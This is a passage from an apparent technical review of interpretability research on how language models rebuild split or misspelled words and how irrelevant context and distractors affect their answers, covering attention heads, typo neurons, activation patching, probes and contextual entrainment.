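Yang and colleagues changed all the heads at once and didn't identify which heads were responsible. Earlier work suggests some candidates. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) found heads in the lower layers of Llama-2-7B that pass information from earlier fragments of a word to later ones, and ranked them among the most important heads in their layers. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) describes a similar head in Pythia-2.8B.

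The most detailed evidence comes from *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026), which used activation patching on words split in two. Success was measured by how similar the last fragment's vector was to the intact word's vector near the end of the network. Llama-2-7B rebuilds "poor" well from "po" and "or" (0.91) but "error" badly from "err" and "or" (0.48). Since both words end in "or", any difference at that fragment must come from what attention brings over from the first fragment.

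Across thousands of such pairs, Busigin and Pinter copied the attention output at the last fragment from the successful word into the failed one. In the model's second layer, this moved the failed word's final vector 53% of the way towards the successful word's. Three heads accounted for most of the effect (39% between them). On a comparable measure, the same patch had an effect of 51% for split words but only 6% for pairs of ordinary words such as "the cat" and "a cat", so these heads do more than pass on whatever came before.

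Unlike filter heads, these joining heads attend to the first fragment in much the same way regardless of what it is. Patching their queries, keys or attention weights changed almost nothing, but the effect came from the values they copied.

For other pairs, the first fragment was the same and the last one differed, as in "folder" and "food". Copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the MLP layer's output closed 53%. Attention therefore brings the earlier fragment to the last one, and the MLP layer combines them. The same two steps appeared in all twelve models tested. They took longer in older designs such as GPT-2, which learn a separate vector for each position in the text, than in designs that encode the distance between tokens.

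Words split into more pieces need a few more layers. In Llama-2-7B, the last piece held most of the necessary information by layer 2 for two-piece words and by layer 6 for six-piece words (counting from zero). The pieces between the first and last passed some of it along. Kaplan and colleagues could decode whole words reliably only several layers later. The two findings are compatible, since a vector may contain enough information to identify a word well before it resembles the word's embedding.

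The two groups disagree about what the MLP layer does. Kaplan and colleagues think it looks the word up in a kind of memory. Busigin and Pinter think it gradually transforms the vector, because the result changed smoothly when they scaled the MLP layer's output up or down. But halving the output of a lookup would also give half of the stored vector, so the smooth change doesn't show which view is right.

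Rebuilding can fail even when no letter is wrong. Llama-2-7B handles "advanced" well when it is split into "ad" and "vanced" but badly when it is split into "advance" and "d", even though the second split looks more natural. After the second split, it predicts "raft" or "iet" next, as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". The model's top prediction for the next token matched its top prediction for the intact word 78% of the time in the best-rebuilt fifth of the words, but only 24% of the time in the worst fifth.

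All of these words had their own token before Busigin and Pinter split them. Their method needs an intact version for comparison, so it can't show whether the same heads join the pieces of rare words. The main experiments also didn't use single characters.

### Why recovery doesn't predict robustness

In Yang and colleagues' own table, Qwen2.5-7B recovers fewer words than Llama-3.2-3B but loses far less accuracy. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models depended on recovered words.

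They argue that robustness depends on early recovery, and Llama does recover most of its words late. This explanation seems to hold within a family of models. On ARC-Easy, the Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters lost 24.5, 6.7 and 2.3 points, and the larger ones recovered more words early. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 also recovered fewer words early than the 9-billion-parameter one, and lost 33.7 points, compared with 3.5 for the larger model. But larger models are better at most things, so size could explain both the early recovery and the robustness.

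Early recovery doesn't explain the differences between model families. Mistral-7B recovers words in roughly the same way as Qwen2.5-7B but loses 58.4 points. Yang and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' designs and didn't find one.

By this score, Qwen recovers 86% of two-letter tokens but only 39% of those with five or more letters. It may rebuild the longer words in a form that doesn't resemble their input embeddings, which the score would miss. This is more likely than the keyword account's explanation, that Qwen needs only some of the words to choose the right answer, because the longer words usually matter more to a question. The patching test that Kaplan and colleagues used on rare words could check whether Qwen rebuilds the longer words, because it measures whether the model can use a vector, whatever the vector looks like.

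Mistral has the opposite problem, which Zheng and colleagues' results on pretrained models may help explain. Recognizing a word and using it in an answer are separate abilities, so a model could be good at the first and poor at the second. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens in Mistral.

### From odd splits to real typos

Most of these experiments used correctly spelled words. A typo changes the letters as well as the split, which makes rebuilding the word much harder. When Kaplan and colleagues swapped two neighbouring letters or added or deleted one, the best match for the last fragment's vector was the intended word about 40% of the time in the best layer, compared with over 80% for words they had only split. When a match in any layer counted as a success, the figures were 66% and 93.2%.

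A small experiment suggests that some of the mechanism is the same. The forum post *Tracing Typos in LLMs* describes a head in the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B that moves information between the fragments of a word. When asked what "comptuer" means, the model answered that it was a computer. With the head switched off, it answered that the word was a verb meaning "to be a part of something". Switching the head off had no noticeable effect on text without typos.

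In a larger set of misspelled words, no other head had a comparable effect on whether the model supplied the correct spelling. All of these words had their first two letters swapped, and the model normally corrected them all, so the result may not extend to harder typos. Backup heads could also have hidden the importance of other heads.

The head seems to pass on some information about the previous fragment's spelling, rather than simply copying the fragment. The tokenizer splits "ewather", a misspelling of "weather", into "ew" and "ather". At "ather", the head's output decodes to words such as "weld", "ward" and "wallet", which all begin with the last letter of "ew". Most of the other examples in the post showed the same pattern. This spelling information would help a later layer recover "weather" from "w" and "ather". Heavier scrambling leaves fewer such clues in the fragments, so the model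 may have to infer the word from the rest of the sentence.

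## The case that repair is spread across the network

A single early head can pass spelling information from one fragment of a word to the next. Working out a badly damaged word from the rest of the sentence probably takes more than one early head, because the model has to process the other words first, and some of those may be damaged too. If repair is spread across the network, many heads and neurons in many layers each contribute a little, and none of them is essential.

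It is hard to test whether repair is spread across the network. If switching off one component does little harm, repair may be spread out, but other components may instead have compensated for the loss, or the model may have been able to answer without repairing anything.

### Four stages of processing

Experiments on clean text give some idea of how the layers might divide the work. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept 72–95% of their top predictions without retraining. Interfering with the first layer was catastrophic, and the last few layers were also sensitive, but the middle layers tolerated both changes well.

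From this and other evidence, Lad and colleagues propose that models process text in four stages.

| Stage | What the layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization (first layers) | Join neighbouring tokens into words and names | Heads attend mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering (early middle) | Work out meaning from the wider context | Probes for the sense of a word such as "bank" work best around the middle, when the logit lens still shows no clear next token |
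| Prediction ensembling (late middle) | Turn the meaning into candidates for the next token | Neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens become common |
| Residual sharpening (last layers) | Remove leftovers and settle on a prediction | Neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens become common |

"Ensembling" means that many neurons contribute to the same prediction. To test for this, the researchers trained probes on 32 neurons of GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes that combined several neurons did better than any single-neuron probe, and occasionally better than the model itself.

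The boundaries between the stages are approximate, and one layer can take part in several. More importantly, all the text was clean, and a network that still works after losing a layer may be bad at reading typos.

### Neurons that respond to typos

In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) looked for the components that deal with typos. They gave ten models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families a dictionary definition, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word ("cygnet"). For each model, they kept only the definitions that were easiest for it, so its accuracy without typos was 100%. They then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important word of each definition.

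"Young" is a single token, but "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg", and a neuron might respond only to the split. As a control, the researchers also split the correctly spelled word into the same number of tokens, for example "y" and "oung". They scored each neuron by how much more active it was with the typo than with either correct version:

$$\Delta_n=s_n^{\text{typo}}-\max\left(s_n^{\text{clean}},\,s_n^{\text{split}}\right).$$

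$s_n$ is the neuron's average activity at the affected word and at the point where the answer begins. A neuron that averages 0.9 with typos, 0.2 with clean words and 0.5 with split words scores 0.4. The researchers called the highest-scoring 0.5% of neurons "typo neurons".

All ten models had many typo neurons in the middle layers. The Gemma models also had many in the first fifth of the network, and the Llama and Qwen models had many in the last fifth. Tsuji and colleagues interpret this using the four stages. They think early and late neurons repair typos using the other fragments of the same word, and middle neurons use the rest of the text.

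But a neuron's layer doesn't show which tokens its information comes from. They also reason that typo neurons naturally occur in the last layers because typos are noise and those layers remove noise. In the four-stage account, though, "noise" means leftover information that doesn't help predict the next token, which has no particular connection with misspelled words in the prompt.

The researchers then compared the effect of switching off the typo neurons with that of switching off the same number of random neurons. Accuracy on clean definitions was 1.00 before they switched any neurons off.

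| Model | Typos, all neurons on | Typos, random neurons off | Typos, typo neurons off | Clean, typo neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
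| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

In every model, switching off typo neurons did more harm than switching off random ones, but the typo neurons don't seem to be specific to typos. In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy fell by 0.13 on definitions with typos and by 0.16 on clean ones. In seven of the ten models, the fall was at least as large on clean text. Only the 3-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models lost more accuracy on text with typos (0.21 against 0.16, 0.13 against 0.08, and 0.11 against 0.07, respectively).

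Tsuji and colleagues conclude that typo neurons also help with grammar and word structure in general. This finding may partly reflect how they selected the neurons. The split control keeps all the original letters, while a typo introduces new fragments, so a neuron could score highly because it responds to "neg" or to a digit inside a word. The score also includes the point where the answer begins, so it may pick out neurons that become active whenever no single answer stands out.

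The researchers acknowledge that their method can't distinguish components that fix typos from components that typos disrupt, so some typo neurons may contribute to the model's errors. They compared 100 definitions that Gemma models still answered correctly after a typo with 100 that the models answered correctly only without the typo. Successful cases had more typo neurons between 20% and 40% of the way through the network. In the two larger models, failed cases had more in the earliest layers. The early middle layers are therefore the best candidates for useful repair, although this comparison shows only a correlation.

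### Heads that respond to typos

Tsuji and colleagues searched for typo heads in a similar way, by measuring how evenly each head spread its attention. Nearly all the heads that changed most with typos spread their attention more widely. They take this as a sign that the heads repair typos by drawing on a broad context. The wider attention could instead be a symptom of the damage, if a damaged word no longer matches a head's query well and its weight goes to other tokens.

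Removing attention heads didn't settle whether repair is spread across the network. The researchers removed the 1.5% of heads that changed most (the "typo heads"), which is 22 heads in Gemma 2 27B. Accuracy on typos fell from 0.95 to 0.67, but removing 22 random heads lowered it to 0.33. Removing random heads also lowered accuracy slightly more in the 9-billion-parameter version. The smallest Gemma was the only one where removing the typo heads lowered accuracy more, to 0.75 compared with 0.80 for random heads.

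Typo heads therefore look relatively unimportant in the larger Gemma models, but a single random selection is a poor baseline. The 22 random heads may have included a few that the model needs for almost everything, because its accuracy on clean definitions also fell sharply, to 0.35. The researchers ran every experiment only once. Repeating this one with other random selections would show how unusual that result was.

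The results from the other families are even less informative. In all three Llama models and the two largest Qwen models, removing either typo heads or random heads left accuracy below 0.2. In Qwen2.5 3B, removing random heads made little difference. Removing typo heads reduced accuracy on typos from 0.92 to 0.41, but it also reduced accuracy on clean text to 0.46.

These collapses are evidence against a strong version of the claim that repair is spread across the network. If every head contributed only a little, removing 1.5% of them should do limited damage. Repair may involve many components and still depend on a few heads that the model needs for any text.

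### How the effect of damage moves through the network

Much of the remaining evidence comes from *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, in which Garg and Beck studied damaged text in two settings. In the first, they trained small transformers with 4 and 10 layers, which had attention heads but no MLP layers, to continue error-free sequences of numbers, such as 46, 47, 49, 52, 56. To test the models, they replaced 10% to 90% of the numbers with zeros or other wrong numbers, always leaving the last number intact.

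The 10-layer model predicted the next number correctly 94.9% of the time when 10% of the numbers were replaced by zeros. Its accuracy fell to 67.0% with 30% replaced and 22.6% with 50% replaced. A model can therefore tolerate some damaged input without having been trained on any.

In the second setting, five chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters answered science questions, common-sense questions and questions about a passage. The researchers had deleted words, replaced words with ones such as "the" and "of", scrambled the inner letters of words or inserted irrelevant sentences. Deleting or replacing words did the most harm, and inserting irrelevant sentences did the least.

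Garg and Beck traced the effect of the damage by patching states from the clean run into the damaged one and measuring how much the logit of the right answer changed. After the first layer of the 10-layer model, patching a damaged position had about 20 times as much effect as patching an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, patching undamaged positions had the larger effect, and near the end almost all of the effect came from patching the prediction position. The chat models showed the same shift, at depths that varied with the task.

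The researchers see this pattern as two-phase repair, but its start and end would appear with any pair of prompts. Before the first layer, the two runs differ only at the damaged positions, so patching anywhere else changes nothing. After the last layer, only patching the final position has an effect, because the model predicts from that position alone. Patching states from "The capital of France is" into "The capital of Spain is" would also produce an effect that starts at the country and ends at "is", although neither sentence needs repair.

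The experiment adds evidence about the route the information takes in between. In the small model, the attention in each layer contributed about equally to the effect at undamaged positions, and the total built up over the first five layers, as we would expect if the information moves gradually rather than in one step. By contrast, Busigin and Pinter found that Llama-2-7B joins word fragments mostly in a single early layer. Because the patch came from a clean run, however, the experiment doesn't show that the model has repaired anything itself.

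The evidence on scrambled words also leaves out examples in which the misspelling changed the number of tokens, because patching needs the same number in both runs. Scrambling usually breaks a word into more tokens, so the remaining examples are probably unrepresentative.

A comparison with two undamaged prompts would help test whether the pattern is specific to repair. If the effect moved from "France" to "is" at the same depth and by the same route as it does from a damaged word, the pattern would reflect only how information travels in general. It would also help to compare damaged prompts the model answers correctly with equally damaged ones it gets wrong.

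### Switching off heads one layer at a time

Garg and Beck also tested whether repair in the 10-layer model depends on particular heads. They forced 4, 6 or all 8 heads in one layer to spread their attention evenly, repeated this for each layer, and averaged the results.

| Numbers replaced by zeros | Accuracy, heads unchanged | Accuracy, all 8 heads in one layer forced to attend evenly |
|---|---|---|
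| 10% | 0.949 | 0.953 |
| 30% | 0.670 | 0.650 |
| 50% | 0.226 | 0.225 |

Accuracy barely changed. An average over ten layers could hide the effect of one important layer, but not easily that of an essential one. If disrupting that layer had always reduced accuracy to zero, the average at 10% damage would have fallen to about 0.85.

So this small model probably has no single layer whose attention is essential, which supports the spread-out account. Attention heads might still do much of the selecting, since two layers could do the same job and disrupting one would leave the other working. Sen Sharma and colleagues had to change dozens of filter heads together, across many layers, to reveal their full effect on how a model chose items from a list. Disrupting several layers of the number model at once would be a stronger test.

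The result is even harder to apply to chat models, because Garg and Beck didn't repeat the experiment on them. The 10-layer model has about 4 million parameters and does only one kind of task. It also has no MLP layers, so it can't contain anything like the typo neurons that seem to matter in the larger models.

### Answering without repairing anything

Garg and Beck count an input as repaired when the model answers correctly despite the damage, but a model can answer correctly without reconstructing what was missing.

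The number sequences are very redundant. In 10, 20, 0, 40, 50, the last two numbers are enough to predict 60, so the model doesn't need to infer that the zero should be 30. When 10% of the numbers are wrong, the second-to-last one is still intact about 90% of the time. Some other sequences need more than two numbers, so the model can't have relied entirely on the last two, but it could still do well by ignoring damaged numbers and combining intact ones, which is closer to the keyword account than to repair.

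With chat models, prior knowledge is a bigger problem. In one science question, George wants to warm his hands quickly by rubbing them, and the model must choose which skin surface will produce the most heat. After the researchers replaced half the text, the question began "an wants to warm or a the by rubbing them" and no longer mentioned hands, skin or heat. They left the answer options undamaged: dry palms, wet palms, palms covered with oil and palms covered with lotion. A reader who knows that rubbing dry surfaces produces more heat can choose correctly without recovering the missing words.

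Garg and Beck acknowledge that prior knowledge may contribute, and they call restoration "spontaneous" only in the small models. A useful control would show a chat model the answer options without the question. The model could well score high, as GPT-4 did in Cao and colleagues' news quiz when random letters replaced the report.

Questions about a passage should leave less room for prior knowledge, and damage to the text did the most harm on these questions. However, some of these failures may be unavoidable. The paper describes the answer in the passage as protected, but in one printed example the replacement turned the answer "84%" into "and%", from which no method of repair could recover the number.

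### Predicting failure before the model answers

Researchers may be able to predict early on whether repair will succeed, even without knowing how it works. Garg and Beck trained linear probes on the chat models' internal states at the last position of a damaged prompt, before the models began to answer. Probes that used only the state after the first layer predicted failure with an average AUC of 0.78. The AUC is the probability that a probe assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen success, so guessing would give 0.5.

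Flagging the riskiest 10% of prompts caught between 16% and 33% of all failures, depending on the model. Flagging 10% of prompts at random would catch 10%. An application could use these flags, for instance, to ask a user to retype a question.

Telling damaged prompts from clean ones was much easier, with AUCs of about 0.96 to 1.00. A model's internal states therefore indicate whether a prompt is damaged far more clearly than whether the damage will lead to a wrong answer.

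Detection also depends on how obvious the damage is. In the 10-layer number model, probes detected zeros almost perfectly after the first layer (AUC 0.978). When the wrong number lay within the sequence's normal range, the AUC was 0.599 after the first layer and rose to 0.839 after the seventh. A plausible wrong number becomes detectable only once the model has compared it with others.

The failure probe may be detecting how damaged the text is or how hard the question is, rather than anything about repair. The figure of 0.78 pools mild and severe damage, so a probe could do fairly well by estimating the amount of damage. Probes can also predict success when the text is undamaged. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that linear probes can do this on ordinary prompts before a model starts to answer. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026)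 reports an AUC of 0.881 for programming tasks, compared with 0.657 from prompt length alone.

For a fairer test, researchers could use only questions that the model answers correctly when they are clean, and train a separate probe for each level of damage. They would also have to keep all versions of a question together in either the training data or the test data, or the probe could learn which questions are hard. If the AUC stayed near 0.78, the first layer would contain information about whether this particular damage matters.

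Busigin and Pinter got better results with a narrower probe, which used only early layers to predict whether a model would successfully join the fragments of a word (AUC 0.94–0.97). The tasks are too different to compare directly, but it makes sense that the outcome for a single word is easier to predict than the answer to a whole question.

### What distinguishes successes from failures

The difference between successful and failed cases grows in later layers. In the 10-layer number model, the state at the prediction position stayed close to the clean one when the model succeeded (a cosine similarity of about 0.95). When the model failed, the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the last layer. Some of this difference is inevitable because the last state determines the prediction, so a different prediction requires a different state.

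When Garg and Beck compared only sequences with the same amount of damage, similarity still predicted success, with AUCs of 0.80–0.95. It was less informative in the chat models. On the multiple-choice questions, the states for right and wrong answers were often equally close to the clean ones, so the difference must have been in smaller details. Probes trained on the full state did better than similarity did.

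The researchers then asked how the rest of the network responds as the state moves away from the clean one. Let $h$ be the clean state at the prediction position, $h+e$ the damaged one, and $g$ the logit of the right answer. They moved a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from $h$ to $h+e$ and measured how far the logit departed from a straight-line prediction:

$$r(\alpha)=\left|\,g(h+\alpha e)-g(h)-\alpha\,\nabla g(h)\cdot e\,\right|.$$

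The gradient $\nabla g(h)$ gives the slope at the clean state. If the slope predicts that the logit will fall by 4 over the full distance and it actually falls by 10, then the error is $r(1)=6$. For short steps, the slope predicted the logit well for both successes and failures. By the last layer, the error over the full distance was about six to eight times as large for failures as for successes. The right answer's score therefore responds more steadily to damage that the model tolerates than to damage that it doesn't.

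Garg and Beck argue that failures involve a more curved response, rather than just a larger displacement $e$. In one comparison, errors were about twice as large for failures as for successes at a quarter of the distance and four times as large at the full distance. They reason that a larger displacement would have kept this ratio constant.

That reasoning has a gap, because a larger displacement alone can also make the ratio grow. The error usually contains a squared term, a cubed term and so on. Doubling the displacement multiplies the squared term by 4 and the cubed term by 8, so the cubed term matters more over longer steps. In some of the failures, the damage may simply have pushed the state further.

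Training can make the response steadier. The researchers trained the 10-layer model further on sequences with half the numbers replaced by zeros. It then took 90% damage to bring its accuracy down to 50%, compared with 40% before. Its accuracy on clean sequences only fell from 99.9% to 99.7%, and the straight-line prediction became more accurate, even after adjusting for the size of the displacement. Training with 90% of the numbers replaced reduced accuracy on clean sequences to 60.0%.

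With 90% damage, only four numbers in a sequence of 40 are intact. To continue the sequence, the trained model has to ignore the zeros and also combine numbers that are far apart. The extra training may therefore have taught it a new method, in which case the improvement is weak evidence of how the original model handled damage. Llama-3-8B also became more robust after training on damaged text, mostly on questions about a passage, but no single level of damage worked best for every task.

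### Detecting damage without suppressing it

A model whose internal states clearly register damage could use that information to limit the damage's influence. *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) examined this in diffusion language models, which start with a blank answer and fill it in over many steps. Every position in these models can attend to the text on both sides, which in principle should help with garbled words because the first fragment of a word can use the fragments that follow it.

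The researchers compared two diffusion models with ordinary models of similar size, using 32 combinations of noise type and severity. LLaDA-8B lost a smaller share of its accuracy than Llama-3-8B in about nine in ten of them. But Dream-7B was no more robust than Qwen2.5-7B, and was less robust on school maths. Access to the text on both sides of a word is evidently not enough to make a model robust.

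Linear probes identified corrupted tokens with more than 93% accuracy in all four models, yet noise made the answers much worse. On school maths, LLaDA's accuracy fell from 62.5% to an average of 43.4%, and Qwen's from 82.5% to 56.8%. Yadav and colleagues suggest that the models detect the noise but fail to suppress it when they produce the answer.

Another explanation is that detecting damage is much easier than undoing it. A probe can detect that "Frnace" is misspelled even if the model hasn't recovered "France". If a word is missing, suppressing noise can't restore it. The probes therefore don't show that the problem lies in how the models produce the answer. The researchers call this evidence correlational and leave activation patching to future work.

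They did test one consequence of their explanation. If the problem arises while the model is producing the answer, cleaning the prompt beforehand shouldn't help. They masked suspicious tokens, had the diffusion model fill in the gaps, and then asked for the answer. On maths problems with wrong-key typos, LLaDA scored 49.5% without this step, 50.0% with the best version, and 42.5% when a spell-checker chose the tokens to mask. None of the five methods gave a reliable improvement.

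Cleaning the prompt could still help, since a perfect correction would restore the original problem, on which LLaDA scored 62.5%. The methods failed because they didn't correctly identify the corrupted tokens. The spell-checker flagged names and mathematical variables, which the model then replaced. Methods that relied on the model's own probabilities missed corrupted tokens, because the model gave even those a probability close to 1 in context. So the information that a linear probe could easily find didn't show up in the model's probabilities.

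The two ordinary models sometimes changed their attention in response to noise. For example, they attended less to words containing foreign letters that look like Latin ones. Yadav and colleagues say the diffusion models lack such a response, but they couldn't measure attention in those models.

To test whether the model suppresses damaged words because it detects them, researchers could remove the probe's direction from the internal states at those words. If attention to the words rose and the answers got worse, the model had been using that signal to limit their effect. If neither changed, it had probably been detecting the damage without acting on it.

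## The case that noise is never fully filtered out

Softmax attention never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, so in one sense it is trivially true that noise is never fully filtered out. The claim is interesting if enough noise gets through to change answers, or at least to weaken the correct ones. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that add distractors or other junk to a question but leave the question intact. The model doesn't have to repair the question, so any harm must come from the added text.

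### What added text does to answers

Older models were easy to distract. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 easy school-maths problems. A problem about how much Maria spends on soap gained a sentence about her neighbour buying shampoo every 10 months, and in one attempt the model mistakenly worked out the cost of soap for 10 months. When OpenAI's code-davinci-002 reasoned step by step, its accuracy fell from 95.0% to 72.4%. Only 6% of the problems were ones it could solve whichever irrelevant sentence was added.

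Accuracy was lower when the irrelevant sentences were on the problem's topic (63.1%) than when they were on other topics (80.7%). Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised overall accuracy to 77.8%, and a majority vote over 20 attempts raised it to 88.1%. At least one of the 20 attempts was right for 99.7% of the problems, so the distractors made correct solutions less likely but rarely impossible.

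Newer models look almost immune until one checks individual questions. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words (random strings of letters) before questions from four benchmarks. They asked each question 20 times with the junk and 20 times without it. If $\Delta_i$ is the resulting change in accuracy on question $i$, then

$$\text{instability}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\Delta_i| .$$

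Suppose the junk raises accuracy on one question from 40% to 60% and lowers it on another from 80% to 60%. The average change is zero, but the instability is 20 points. Answers also vary by chance between runs, so the researchers estimated this variation and subtracted it. The table gives results in percentage points for MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The models answered without step-by-step reasoning.

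| Model | Average change | Instability | Average loss on the worst-affected 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

The junk helps on some questions and hurts on others, so the average hides its effect. The affected questions differ from model to model, with no correlation between models. A model was somewhat more likely to change an answer it had been unsure of, so the junk may often have only a small influence, enough to change a close decision. Ten junk tokens were enough to have a measurable effect.

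Step-by-step reasoning reduced the problem but didn't remove it. In GPT-4.1, it lowered the instability from 4.3 to 1.3 points.

Some models seem to ignore a lot of irrelevant text. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), models had to follow a four-step chain of rules hidden among irrelevant rules. Several open models, including Qwen3.5-9B, answered every problem correctly with 128 irrelevant rules, though DeepSeek-R1 14B fell to 65% accuracy with 64. The noise may still have affected the perfect scorers internally, but not enough to make any of their answers wrong.

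Even if some noise always gets through, training seems to reduce the amount. The technical report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) found that irrelevant documents cut the model's scores on factual questions by 30–40%. After training on questions with irrelevant documents attached, the loss was 10%. In their tests on maths problems with distractors, Yang and colleagues also found that training with strong distractors made models more robust.

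### Words in the prompt become likelier in the answer

Noise can get through when a model copies it. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), Niu, Yuan and colleagues show that any token in the prompt becomes more likely to appear in the output, even if it has nothing to do with the question, an effect they call contextual entrainment. For example, putting the word "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes makes "Promotion" a more likely answer. The probability of such a word is normally between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and it can rise 10 to 100 times.

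If "A B" appears early in a text and "A" comes up again, language models tend to predict "B". Entrainment doesn't need this kind of repetition, but it does depend somewhat on meaning, since false statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

Niu and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions about capital cities. Adding a sentence about another country's capital raised that city's logit from 8.75 to 12.99 and its average rank among all possible next tokens from about 1,757 to about 38. The right city still ranked first, but its logit lead over the distracting city shrank from 10.8 to 7.7. This is good evidence that noise can remain even when the model answers correctly.

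To find the heads responsible, the researchers trained a mask to switch off as few heads as possible while restoring the right answer's lead. For capital cities, the mask switched off 36 of the model's 1,024 heads. With these off, adding the sentence raised the distracting city's logit only from 7.87 to 8.01, and the city's average rank was about 1,290. The model's performance on other tasks, such as translation and spelling correction, fell only slightly.

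### Shared heads or separate ones

The same search found different heads for different kinds of fact, from 30 heads for the languages of countries to 110 for the makers of products. Niu and colleagues concluded that the heads are specific to each kind of fact, but two later studies found more overlap.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found that 26 models became more likely to repeat whole sentences from the prompt. For example, after "Paris is part of France. Which country is Tokyo in?", a model becomes more likely to reply "Paris is part of France". In six of the models, they searched for entrainment heads separately for 16 relations, then kept the heads that at least half of the searches had selected. Switching off these shared heads, which made up 2–4% of all heads, reduced the average increase in log-probability per token from 2.02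 to 1.11, while switching off random heads left it at 2.01.

Switching off the shared heads also recovered some accuracy. Five of the six models lost about 9.5 percentage points on average when given the extra sentence, and regained about 4 with the heads off. Halving the copying thus recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy in these models, as one would expect if copying causes much of the harm from this kind of distractor. The sixth model, the plain pretrained Gemma-2-9B, got almost every answer wrong with the extra sentence, and switching off the heads barely helped.

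In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026), Zheng and Shi tested whether heads found for one relation work for others. They selected 80 heads in Llama-3.1-8B for each of 19 kinds of relation, using prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". They also selected 80 heads using a mixture of all the relations, and 75 of these appeared in at least one relation-specific set.

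They measured success by the right answer's lead over the distracting one:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{lead with heads off}-\text{lead with distractor}}{\text{lead without distractor}-\text{lead with distractor}} .$$

The mixed set had an average recovery of 1.46, slightly above the 1.40 of the relation-specific sets. Heads that the separate searches rarely selected had a recovery of 0.08. But heads chosen for a broader family of relations still had a recovery of 0.96 after the researchers excluded the mixed set. Models therefore probably have a shared core of entrainment heads, plus others that matter more for particular relations.

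A recovery above 1 means that the right answer has a bigger lead than it had before the distractor was added. Niu and colleagues' results on capital-city questions, where the same formula gives $(13.20-7.69)/(10.76-7.69)\approx 1.8$, suggest why this can happen. With the entrainment heads switched off, the sentence about another country still raised the right city's logit by 1.7, presumably because it showed what kind of answer to give. Switching off the heads seems to remove the distracting word's effect but keep this hint.

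It isn't clear whether entrainment shrinks as models grow. In the Qwen3 family, Liu and Chu found that it fell from 3.91 in the smallest model to 3.35 in the largest. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) reports mixed results in the older Cerebras-GPT family. As the models got larger, related sentences raised the distracting word's logit less (from 7.06 to 3.90), but irrelevant sentences and random words raised it more (from 3.02 to 4.61 and from 0.82 to 1.97, respectively).

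Copying can't fully explain the harm. Zhang and colleagues' pseudo-words changed which answer option the models chose. The pseudo-words don't match any of the options, so making them more likely shouldn't favour one option over another.

### How a distractor weakens the right answer

The most detailed study of this other kind of harm is *The Intrusion Pathway*, by Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026). They placed different sentences before "The capital of Germany is" and measured how much the logit of "Berlin" changed.

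| Text before the question | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

The longer sentence about computers lowered the logit for "Berlin" almost as much as a false statement about the capital did. A fall of 2.3 makes "Berlin" about ten times less likely relative to any token whose logit stays the same.

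But the other logits usually fall too. On average across the factual questions for Llama-3.1-8B, a short irrelevant sentence lowered the right answer's logit by 1.45 but its lead over the strongest competitor by only 0.28. An irrelevant Wikipedia paragraph of about 100 tokens lowered them by 1.88 and 1.20. In Qwen2.5-7B, the short sentence raised the right answer's logit. The shifts in the table therefore overstate the risk of a wrong answer, especially for short distractors.

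Entrainment explains why the logit for "Computers" rises but not why the logit for "Berlin" falls, since each token has its own logit. Kukreja and colleagues looked for the cause in GPT-2 XL and four larger models of about 7 billion parameters each, none of them with chat training.

The model seems to retain its information about Germany when the prompt includes an irrelevant sentence. MLP layers added about the same amount of related information at the position of "Germany" with or without that sentence. They also added information related to computers at "Computers", and some attention heads then copied words from the irrelevant sentence to the prediction position.

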